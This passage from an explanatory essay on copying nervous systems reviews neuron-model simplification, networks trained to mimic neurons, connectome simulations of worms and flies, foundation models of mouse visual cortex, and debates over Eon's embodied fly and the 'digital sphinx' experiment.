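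Neuroscientists have been removing detail from the classic model of a neuron for decades. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. Its state consists of the voltage V and three numbers between 0 and 1 that describe gates in the ion channels. The sodium channels have a fast gate m and a slow gate h, and the potassium channels have a slow gate n. The voltage follows

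C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. Each g is the greatest conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that type stops. The last term is a constant leak. Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at its own speed:

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V), and likewise for h and n

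A spike starts when m rises and lets sodium in, and ends when h falls and n rises.

The fast gate, m, settles in about half a millisecond or less, while the others can take several milliseconds. A modeller can therefore remove one variable by replacing m with m∞(V), for the same reason that a model of a laser can leave out the atoms. Researchers who ran the full model also noticed that h + n stays roughly constant, so h can be replaced by a constant minus n. The resulting model has only two variables, V and n, and still produces realistic spikes.

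The speeds of the gates justify the first simplification, and a regularity in the full model's behaviour justifies the second. A computer program could have found either, and finding them did not require knowing that the squid uses this axon to escape from predators.

Going further, to the simplest point neuron, leaves only

C dV/dt = I − g_L (V − E_L)

along with a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. This relies partly on the gates barely moving below the threshold, which a modeller can check in a single cell. It also relies on the receiving neurons responding to when a spike arrives and not to its exact shape. That is a fact about the rest of the circuit, and no amount of work on an isolated neuron could establish it.

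Unlike the point neuron above, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron can fire just after an inhibitory input ends, because the inhibition has opened the slow sodium gate. Some circuits use these rebound spikes to produce rhythms, so whether the simplification is safe depends on the circuit. A modeller could find out by understanding the circuit or by simulating it with each kind of neuron, but simulating it requires a model of the circuit.

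### Training a network to replace a neuron

Large neurons in the cortex are harder to simplify by hand because their dendrites do some of the computing. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used machine learning instead. They gave a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex many patterns of synaptic input, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its responses. They needed a seven-layer network to match the model accurately.

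According to Nautilus, each of those layers had 128 units, whereas a single unit was enough to match a simple point neuron, so the network's size is a rough measure of how much the cell computes. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the cell's NMDA receptors, channels that make dendritic branches respond nonlinearly, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The search therefore helped them locate the source of the complexity.

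*Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a very different result from 2003, in which Poirazi and Mel matched a pyramidal neuron with a network of only two layers. But studies of that period tried to reproduce a neuron's firing rate averaged over time, while Beniaguev and his colleagues tried to reproduce the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. A team that doesn't know which of these the brain depends on can't say how small its replacement neuron can be.

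*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the seven-layer network at 9.2 million trainable parameters and notes that adding layers beyond the fourth barely improved its accuracy. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the network was so large because its general-purpose design was poorly suited to neurons. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), they built a model with slowly decaying internal memories and two stages of nonlinear processing, loosely based on how dendrites and the cell body combine inputs. It matched the same detailed cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many.

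This is good evidence that biological ideas can make a copy much smaller than undirected training does. But these ideas are about how a neuron responds to its inputs, not what the cortex computes or why it contains such neurons, so they are closer to knowledge of details than to principles.

Both teams also started with a working detailed model, which could generate as much training data as they wanted. No living cell could do this. Any process that the model's builders left out is also missing from the replacements. A trained network of this kind only simulates the neuron, because its internal workings differ from the neuron's. A brain model built from such networks could still be an emulation at the level of whole neurons, as long as the signals passing between them followed the right dynamics.

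### Pruning a fly's nerve cord

A study of how flies walk is probably the closest anyone has come to running the state-machine procedure on a nervous system. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Biologists had long believed that such circuits drive walking, but had not identified the neurons responsible in any animal. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues looked for one in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

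They took the part of a male fly's connectome that controls the front legs, with 4,604 neurons and about 3.8 million synapses, and gave each neuron i a firing rate rᵢ that follows

τᵢ drᵢ/dt = [ rᵢᵐᵃˣ tanh( (aᵢ / rᵢᵐᵃˣ)(Iᵢ + b Σ wᵢⱼ rⱼ − θᵢ) ) ]₊ − rᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. The constant b scales these inputs relative to the outside input Iᵢ. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, and the tanh function makes the rate level off at a maximum. The connectome provides the weights but doesn't include each neuron's gain a, threshold θ, maximum rate or time constant τ. That left 18,416 unknown numbers, which the team drew at random from plausible ranges and redrew for every run.

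Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Pugliese and colleagues switched on 933 of them in the simulation, one at a time, and scored from 0 to 1 how rhythmically the leg's motor neurons fired. Only 37 scored above 0.5. One of them was DNg100, which other researchers had already shown can make even headless flies walk.

The pruning started from the simulation with DNg100 switched on. The program silenced one neuron at random, favouring less active ones. If the rhythm score stayed above 0.5, the program left the neuron silenced, and otherwise restored it. It repeated this until it could remove no more neurons. Of 1,024 runs, 62 percent ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory.

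The three neurons produce a rhythm in a simple way. DNg100 excites the neuron E1, which excites E2, which excites the inhibitory neuron I1. After a short delay, I1 silences E1 and E2. I1 then loses its input and falls quiet, so DNg100 can excite E1 again. Nobody had to know this before the search, so in this case search led to understanding. Old mathematical work on neural networks also helps explain why there are three neurons. One excitatory neuron and one inhibitory neuron can oscillate if the excitatory neuron excites itself, but fly neurons rarely do that, so the circuit needs a second excitatory neuron.

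The team ran several checks:

- Adding random noise of up to 10 percent to the synapse counts, about the uncertainty in the connectome, did not destroy the rhythm in the full network.
- Pruning a second connectome, from a female fly, usually ended with four neurons. E1 and E2 were among them, but the inhibitory neuron was a different one.
- Silencing either E1 or E2 in the full network stopped the rhythm. Silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons made up for it.
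- Replacing the firing rates with spiking point neurons gave a similar rhythm in the three-neuron circuit.

These results make E1 and E2 look important and I1 look replaceable. They also show that this kind of search, unlike the procedure for finite machines, doesn't have a single answer, because removing neurons in a different order may leave a different circuit. The program guarantees only that removing any one of the remaining neurons would spoil the rhythm.

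Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions of the full simulation in living flies using optogenetics, which switches on genetically modified neurons with light. The first was that stimulating DNg100 more strongly would speed up stepping, and in headless flies it did. The second was that stimulating DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied, would produce rhythmic leg movements. It did, although the movements looked more like searching for a foothold than walking.

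Both experiments test the full network. Testing the small circuit directly would mean silencing E1 or E2 in a real fly, which will require new genetic tools. Unlike the full network, the small circuit does not change the frequency of its rhythm when DNg100 is driven harder, so a minimal copy of the fly's walking system made from these three neurons couldn't change pace. The program did not select for control of speed because the score measured only whether there was a rhythm.

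*Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that a second team, led by Salil Bidaye, found a circuit of five neurons by tracing connections from descending neurons and experimenting on headless flies. Only one of the five belongs to the group of three. The five-neuron circuit connects to cells that inhibit the circuit on the opposite side, which could explain how left and right legs alternate, something the simulation never reproduced. Ronald Calabrese, a biologist who took part in neither study, pointed out that Bidaye's method considers only direct connections and may also have missed neurons.

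The search also used more functional understanding than its random removals suggest. To write the score, the researchers had to know which neuron to switch on, which neurons to read out, and that walking requires a rhythm. It is much harder to decide what the score should measure when a program prunes a piece of hippocampus. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* raises the same problem about copying in general. The score could instead require the pruned model to reproduce all of the fuller model's outgoing signals. That needs less insight, but it would probably let the program remove far fewer neurons.

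### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Random parameters worked in the fly simulation partly because a rhythm is easy to produce. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated some 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synaptic strengths. This circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, the small stomach network in lobsters and crabs that Byrnes cites. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters, and some of these differed greatly from one another in their synaptic strengths and ion channels.

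This is encouraging if the goal is only a working rhythm, because a search could find any of hundreds of thousands of acceptable answers, and small measurement errors may not matter. Real animals also seem to use different answers, since the same neuron can have quite different properties in different individuals.

A circuit's behaviour may not be enough to infer its parameters, because wrong parameters may show up only when conditions change. Marder's laboratory has found that circuits from different crabs keep similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures but break down in different ways when they get hot enough. A copy with the wrong parameters might pass every test at ordinary temperatures and still fail to predict what that particular crab's circuit would do in warm water.

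The same problem affects pruning, because whether a circuit needs a certain ion channel may depend on the strengths of the others. A program that prunes one version of the model could remove something that another version needs. Pugliese and colleagues dealt with this by pruning many versions with different random parameters and looking for neurons that nearly always survived. Averaging is less reliable, because it can turn the parameters of several similar model neurons into a neuron that behaves unlike any of them, as Golowasch, Marder and colleagues found in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). This could be a problem for plans to copy a brain using typical values measured from samples of each cell type.

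### Learning from recordings alone

The approaches so far all started from a detailed model or a connectome. Some people propose recording a brain's activity and behaviour and training a network to reproduce them, without a connectome or a theory of how the brain works. The commenter who proposed the digital mouse argued that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode its structure, so a network trained on enough of this data should recover at least part of that structure.

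The best test so far is in the mouse visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed videos to mice while recording their neural activity there. They trained the central part of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The network also received the animals' running speed, pupil size and eye position. To model a new mouse, the team kept the central part fixed and fitted only the parts that handle the mouse's viewpoint, behaviour and individual neurons.

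The model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. With the shared central part, the model needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to pass a median score of 0.65, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. It also predicted responses to moving dots and striped patterns better than those models did, although it had been trained only on natural videos. It could also help classify neurons' anatomical types from their activity alone, which supports the commenter's claim that recordings contain information about structure.

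Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, then examined the inside of the model as a physiologist would examine a brain, showing it drifting stripes and flowing patterns and comparing its artificial neurons with recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. The early layers contained a large group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus, unlike any cells in the retina. The middle of the model most resembled visual cortex. The part that produces the final predictions relied for its accuracy on a large number of specialised features, which the team considered biologically implausible. They call the model only a "partial digital twin".

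The comparison with the retina is somewhat harsh, since the model never trained on retinal recordings. But the model clearly reaches similar outputs by a different route, which makes it a simulation. The stomatogastric results suggest that this will be common when models are trained only to match recorded activity. Bertram and colleagues use knowledge of how real visual systems work to propose design changes that would bring the model closer to biology, such as adding feedback loops to the early layers.

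Several groups are now applying the approach on a larger scale. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, among others, have released or started building such models this year. Neuroscientists disagree about whether predicting a brain's activity will help explain it. Bing Wen Brunton, one of the leaders of the fly-walking study, and Patrick Mineault debated that question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November.

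Stanford's "digital twin" plan, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, began that month and will record the human brain from outside the skull. According to The Transmitter, it aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. The project will combine a powerful form of MRI, which locates activity well but times it poorly, with a wearable helmet that senses the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but struggles to locate their source (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). In mid-November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

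The MRI resolves activity to about a millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) addresses this limit with what it calls the super-resolution modeling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model made to match both kinds of recording, along with detailed behaviour, will represent brain activity more finely than either recording does, and perhaps as finely as electrodes inside the brain could.

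This is plausible up to a point, because each method rules out some patterns that the other allows. But many different arrangements of activity among 50,000 neurons would produce the same signals outside the head, just as many sets of parameters produce the same stomach rhythm. The project plans to test its model on conditions and datasets left out of training. Success would show that the model predicts images of the brain, but confirming the finer detail would require recordings from inside the brain. The project's stated aims are to advance research and treatment, and a model could serve both without being an emulation.

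Byrnes's objection about memories that never surface in the recordings still applies to emulating a particular person. Such a memory is stored in the person's synapses, and Byrnes thinks the only way to get it is to look at them under a microscope. Similarly, the two-button device's secret sequence appears in the table but not in the records of someone who never entered it.

If every synapse has some slight effect on activity, the recordings might contain a faint trace of the memory. That trace would be very hard to separate from the noise, because the Stanford plan comes to only about 140 hours per person, or one five-thousandth of an eighty-year life. Byrnes adds that people's motives depend heavily on hunger, pain and hormones. The brain handles many of these signals in deep regions that are hard to record, so a network could learn to talk like someone but get many of their motives wrong.

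The second network in the digital-mouse proposal would work from brain scans and might recover these memories, so it is a partial remedy. But it would need a scan detailed enough to show the synapses, and many other brains that researchers had both recorded and scanned, so the proposal would no longer avoid having to map the brain.

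## What copies of worm and fly brains have shown

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system for decades and one of an adult fly's brain since 2024. Running these maps on a computer is the closest anyone has come to testing the copying route. The results are easy to misread, because a model may move like an animal because of its wiring, what its builders already knew about the circuits, or a component they trained to produce that movement. The results also depend on what the builders counted as success, since, as Koene argued, nobody can test a copy without deciding what it should do.

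### Why 302 neurons have not been enough

The worm's map shows which neurons share synapses and how many. It doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly, or how fast, and it leaves out every signal that travels outside synapses. The neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

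Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head. Boyden and Körding want this kind of system identification for the whole animal.

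Only 1,310 of the pairs, or 6 percent, passed a strict test for a reliable effect of one neuron on the other. Pairs connected by a synapse were more likely to pass than pairs that weren't, but in a large fraction of the connected pairs, the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

To find out what the map predicts, Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment with synapse counts from the connectome, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. They scored the agreement with a measure called R²:

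R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0.

To test whether only the connections' strengths and signs were wrong, the team fitted both to the measurements without adding connections that the map lacks. Agreement improved but stayed poor. They then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides and other signals that act outside synapses. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, though still not well, so signals missing from the map explain at least part of the gap. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produces strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent.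 The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through signals outside synapses, and some signals of this kind take less than a second.

The measurements also produced a better model than the map did. For each pair of neurons that responded, the team calculated a kernel, a curve describing how activity in the first neuron becomes activity in the second. A simulation built from these kernels best predicted which neurons tend to be active together in undisturbed worms. Fitting may explain part of its advantage, because the simulation did much better when the team drove it through six neurons chosen because they gave the best match. Still, the team got this improvement without having to explain what any neuron computes.

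The atlas falls well short of an emulation. It averages over many worms, and responses for the same pair of neurons varied in size, timing and even sign. The genetic changes made the animals sluggish, so their signalling may not be normal. The team also activated only one neuron at a time, which doesn't show how inputs combine. Activating every pair of the 188 head neurons once at the same pace would take about 146 hours, while the original study recorded for 75 hours at most.

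The problem may be less severe in larger animals. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusing peptides suit a tiny worm, but that in a mammal's brain they might act more slowly, more weakly or only part of the way across.

The most ambitious worm models now join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes the leading one as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a narrower model, which covers a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward crawling. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to compare the results with the atlas. Without any stimulus, the model settled into a state that favours moving forward.

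### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Two groups modeled the fly's brain before anyone had its full connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe these models, from 2019 and 2022, which covered about 15 percent of the fly's neurons and estimated many connections from how close the cells lie to each other. One model used point neurons and the other used more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Neither could predict much about specific neurons or circuits, so the added detail did not make up for the missing connectome.

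Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had nearly the reverse, a map of the whole central brain and very little information about its cells. They simulated 127,400 neurons with some 50 million synapses and gave every neuron the same properties. If v is a neuron's voltage and g is its synaptic input,

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T  and  dg/dt = −g / τ

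T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every synapse it passes through, or subtracts that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v rises 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

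The signs came from a program that predicts each neuron's transmitter, and nearly all the other numbers came from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 millivolts was the only free parameter.

Researchers use the model by activating a few sensory neurons and seeing which other neurons fire. The team already knew which neurons taste sugar, and that the motor neuron MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The path between them had to come from the wiring. When the team activated the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100.

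The researchers then screened 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. They activated each type at 50 spikes per second in the simulation and with light in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis extended.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The model's positive predictions were more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct and they identified 10 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis. Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 percent were correct. Excluding the screen, which contains many easy negatives, 84 percent were correct.

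Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding on weak sugar but would not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. Researchers had thought that these neurons attract flies to food. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two classes of touch neuron connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the class with 103 synapses would activate the cell, though the synapse counts might suggest that both would, and recordings from flies confirmed the prediction.

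The model's failures seem to come from features of real neurons that its identical point neurons lack. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron often changes nothing. This may be why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which could trigger feeding in a real fly by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model also missed Usnea, which flies need for normal feeding. Blocking a gene that cells use to process peptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so these cells probably signal with a peptide that the wiring doesn't show.

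On pathways like these, the results support scale separation at the level of point neurons. A copy of only the feeding reflex could leave out the cells' shapes and most of their chemistry. But Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because both have well-defined inputs and outputs that had already been studied closely. They also warned that the model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, and mostly tested whether a neuron responds or matters at all. The worm's wiring failed a harder test, which scored the size of the response in every measured pair of neurons. The two studies therefore don't show that a fly is easier to copy than a worm.

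### Adding an assumed purpose

To detect motion, an eye has to compare the light at neighbouring points at slightly different times. The comparison depends on how fast each cell responds, which a connectome doesn't show. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap with an assumption about what the circuit is for.

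Researchers modelled part of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type share a response speed and a resting voltage, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. The researchers set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

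The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did the task best with 26 earlier studies of real cells. Some cells respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets dimmer. The models' typical prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the cells where the fly first detects the direction of motion.

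Lappalainen and colleagues then tested what the wiring and the task each contributed. Models with the real wiring and random parameters still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light well, but predicted direction poorly. Models trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. The preference for light or dark therefore came largely from the wiring and the signs of its connections, while direction needed both the wiring and the task.

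This combines the two routes. The team had to know that the circuit detects motion, which is functional understanding, but not how it does so. Training produced a mechanism they could then study. The method is harder to extend to the rest of the brain because someone has to state each circuit's task, and as Fiete says, people don't know what most circuits do.

Even with the right task, the 50 models did not all agree. In real flies, a subtype of T4 cell called T4c responds to upward motion. Models in which T4c preferred upward motion had an average task error of 5.297. Those in which it preferred downward motion averaged 5.316, less than half a percent worse, and those in which it had no preference averaged 5.357. Task error therefore hardly distinguishes models with the correct preference from those with the opposite one. The models with the opposite preference also had the wrong light preferences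 in two types of cell that feed into T4, so measuring T4c's preferred direction in one real fly is enough to discard them and correct all three predictions.

### How many recordings would settle it

A connectome can leave activity undetermined even in a simple circuit. Suppose an input drives neuron B, which drives neuron C. B multiplies its input by a, and C multiplies what it gets from B by b. If C's activity is always six times the input, a and b could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 1 and 6. The wiring is the same in each case, but B's activity differs. Recording B as well as C determines both a and b.

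Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to study how many neurons in a large network someone has to record to predict the activity of the others. One network, the teacher, represents the brain. The other, the student, has the same connectome but not the same neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to input. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

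Student networks trained to copy a teacher network inferred the activity of its unrecorded neurons well above chance when they had its connectome. Without the connectome, they could not infer that activity. The minimum number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns that make up the activity. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of the same five patterns, it has five dimensions. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, from the larva's movement circuit and the adult's sense of direction.

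This helps copiers, who can't expect to record every neuron in a mammal soon. The theory also estimates which neurons are most worth recording. But nobody knows the dimensionality of a whole brain across everything an animal does, and it is probably much higher than that of one circuit doing one thing. The student also had the right kind of equations, which a worm model without peptides lacks. Extra recordings might only push that model's parameters towards values that hide the omission.

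Activity is also easier to predict from wiring when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its connections and its task. The median correlation between predicted and true neuron activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 in those with 80%. When they added estimates of connection strength, even noisy ones, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density, so measuring synapse strength could greatly reduce the need for recordings.

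### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video in which a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published soon afterwards, more modestly describes the fly as an integration of parts that mostly already existed.

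| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The connectome model of Shiu and colleagues |
| Visual system | The task-trained model of Lappalainen and colleagues |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation with 87 joints |
| Leg movements in walking | Existing NeuroMechFly controllers, slightly modified |
| Links from the world to sensory neurons, and from the brain to movement | Set by hand |

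Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its outputs and moves the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The connectome then determines whether that activity reaches the descending neurons that trigger grooming. Other descending neurons control steering and forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding.

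The brain model's wiring carried signals from the senses to a small set of commands. The model has no nerve cord, so separate controllers that had learned to imitate real flies turned those commands into leg movements. The visual system was connected, but the company called it "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

Reports conflict about what was trained. The Transmitter wrote that Eon Systems used deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns by trial and reward, to connect the parts and make them walk like a fly. Eon described reinforcement learning as one way to link a brain to a body, but said it had chosen its own links by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. By its account, the walking controllers and the visual model had been trained, but the connectome model and its links to the body had not. Eon did not release its code with the announcement,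 so outsiders had to rely on the company's description.

*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild part of the fly on a laptop. The copy moved forwards because the program directly stimulated P9, a neuron type that makes flies walk. At first it seemed to be heading for sugar, which shows how easily a viewer can mistake direct stimulation for a decision by the simulated fly. The hobbyist concluded that Eon had also stimulated P9, but Eon says it used a different neuron, oDN1, as its signal for forward speed, so the episode doesn't settle how Eon's fly walked.

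Eon Systems defends its use of a few descending neurons by comparing them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, whose positions let you predict a lot about the car's movement without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes. But if the machinery that turns those neurons' signals into movement wasn't copied from the fly, smooth movement is only weak evidence about how the real fly works.

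Eon also acknowledges that its fly has only a few senses and behaviours, uses a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning. The company says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour, and expects that doing so will require more learning, more functional data and better links to the body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

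### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill posted a rebuttal in the form of an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and taught the combination to walk. The model works in a loop:

1. Sensors in the simulated fly body report the angles and speeds of its joints. The program mixes these 148 signals at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without regard to what those neurons normally sense.
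2. The signals pass through a simulation of all 302 worm neurons, with strengths based on synapse counts. Nobody trains this part.
3. An artificial network, the decoder, reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons and turns it into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.

The team trained the decoder with deep reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting animal walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body.

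The sphinx simulates a fly's walk without emulating a fly, since its connectome is a worm's. A realistic walk therefore doesn't show that the brain inside a model is right, even if the model uses a fly's connectome in the same position. This doesn't mean that the connectome in Eon's fly contributes as little, because Eon says it did not train a decoder to read it. However, both models took their walking from a component that had learned to imitate flies.

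Brunton's team also suggested that a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm connectome, since all the learning takes place in the decoder. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The first of three eLife reviewers asked them to do so by shuffling the connectome or replacing it with a random network or some other simple system. The reviewer warned that without such controls, the paper risked the same lack of rigour it criticised. The reviewer agreed that Eon's claims deserved a challenge, but wanted the paper's warning to cover any trained model with many parameters, and noted that imitating a stretch of movement may not be very hard.

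The other reviewers doubted that the sphinx was quite as meaningless as its makers said. The second reviewer suggested that the decoder might be exploiting a real source of rhythm in the worm's wiring, since worms crawl in rhythmic waves and walking is also rhythmic. The third made a similar point, and suspected that it would be harder to get a worm's connectome to support visual navigation or an internal compass. This reviewer also asked: if the team had put a fly's brain in the model and connected the senses correctly, how could they have known that the model was useless? The eLife version of the paper is unrevised, so it doesn't answer these points.

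### Running the wiring without training it

A few months later the Janelia research campus in Virginia released a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, which let many more people try such experiments. The connectome includes the nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons in a single animal. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a system that runs this network of about 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip.

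Members of the public soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing the games Beat Saber and Doom, moving around in Minecraft and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not use the connectome to get from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until it could do the task. Mineault enjoyed the results and welcomed the public's interest, but stressed that nobody had uploaded a fly.

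In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) published a stricter experiment, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the published settings from the 2024 brain model and no training. Two fixed rules linked the network to the NeuroMechFly body. One turned odours and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps, and used signals from the brain to make the fly turn.

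The simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number and signs of connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from a successful fly, replayed without senses | 2% |

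The mushroom body is the part of the brain where flies learn about odours. The last row shows that the flies were responding to the arena rather than following a sequence of steps that happened to work. The team also made the flies avoid an odour by weakening some of the mushroom body's output synapses when dopamine arrived, which is roughly how real flies learn to avoid odours.

This is much better evidence for the fly's wiring than the sphinx could be for a worm's. But the researchers still built knowledge of function into the rules. They knew which brain signals usually mean approach and avoidance, and used them to steer. In their model, more activity on one side of the leg circuits turns the body away from that side, while the corresponding command in a real fly turns it towards that side.

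Tests outside the body gave more mixed results. Minnick and colleagues took 15 pathways whose role in behaviour other researchers had established, and wrote down what would count as success before running each test. Seven passed in full. As a rule, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input. One of the failures was the fly's escape reflex, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre excites a motor neuron for jumping. The two neurons are connected by only 13 chemical synapses and rely mainly on electrical ones, which the map lacks. When the team added an electrical connection by hand, the pathway worked.

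The odour circuit went wrong in a different way. A real fly represents a smell with 5 to 10 percent of its Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the model, 68 percent fired for either of two odours, and nearly as many kept firing with no odour. To bring the figure into the fly's range, the team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength. They could tell that the model was wrong, and when they had fixed it, because other researchers had measured how real Kenyon cells respond. One cause may be that the program that identifies transmitters mislabelled the cell that normally inhibits the Kenyon cells as excitatory. Better measurement can correct this kind of error without a theory of smell.

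### When a shuffled brain is a fair comparison

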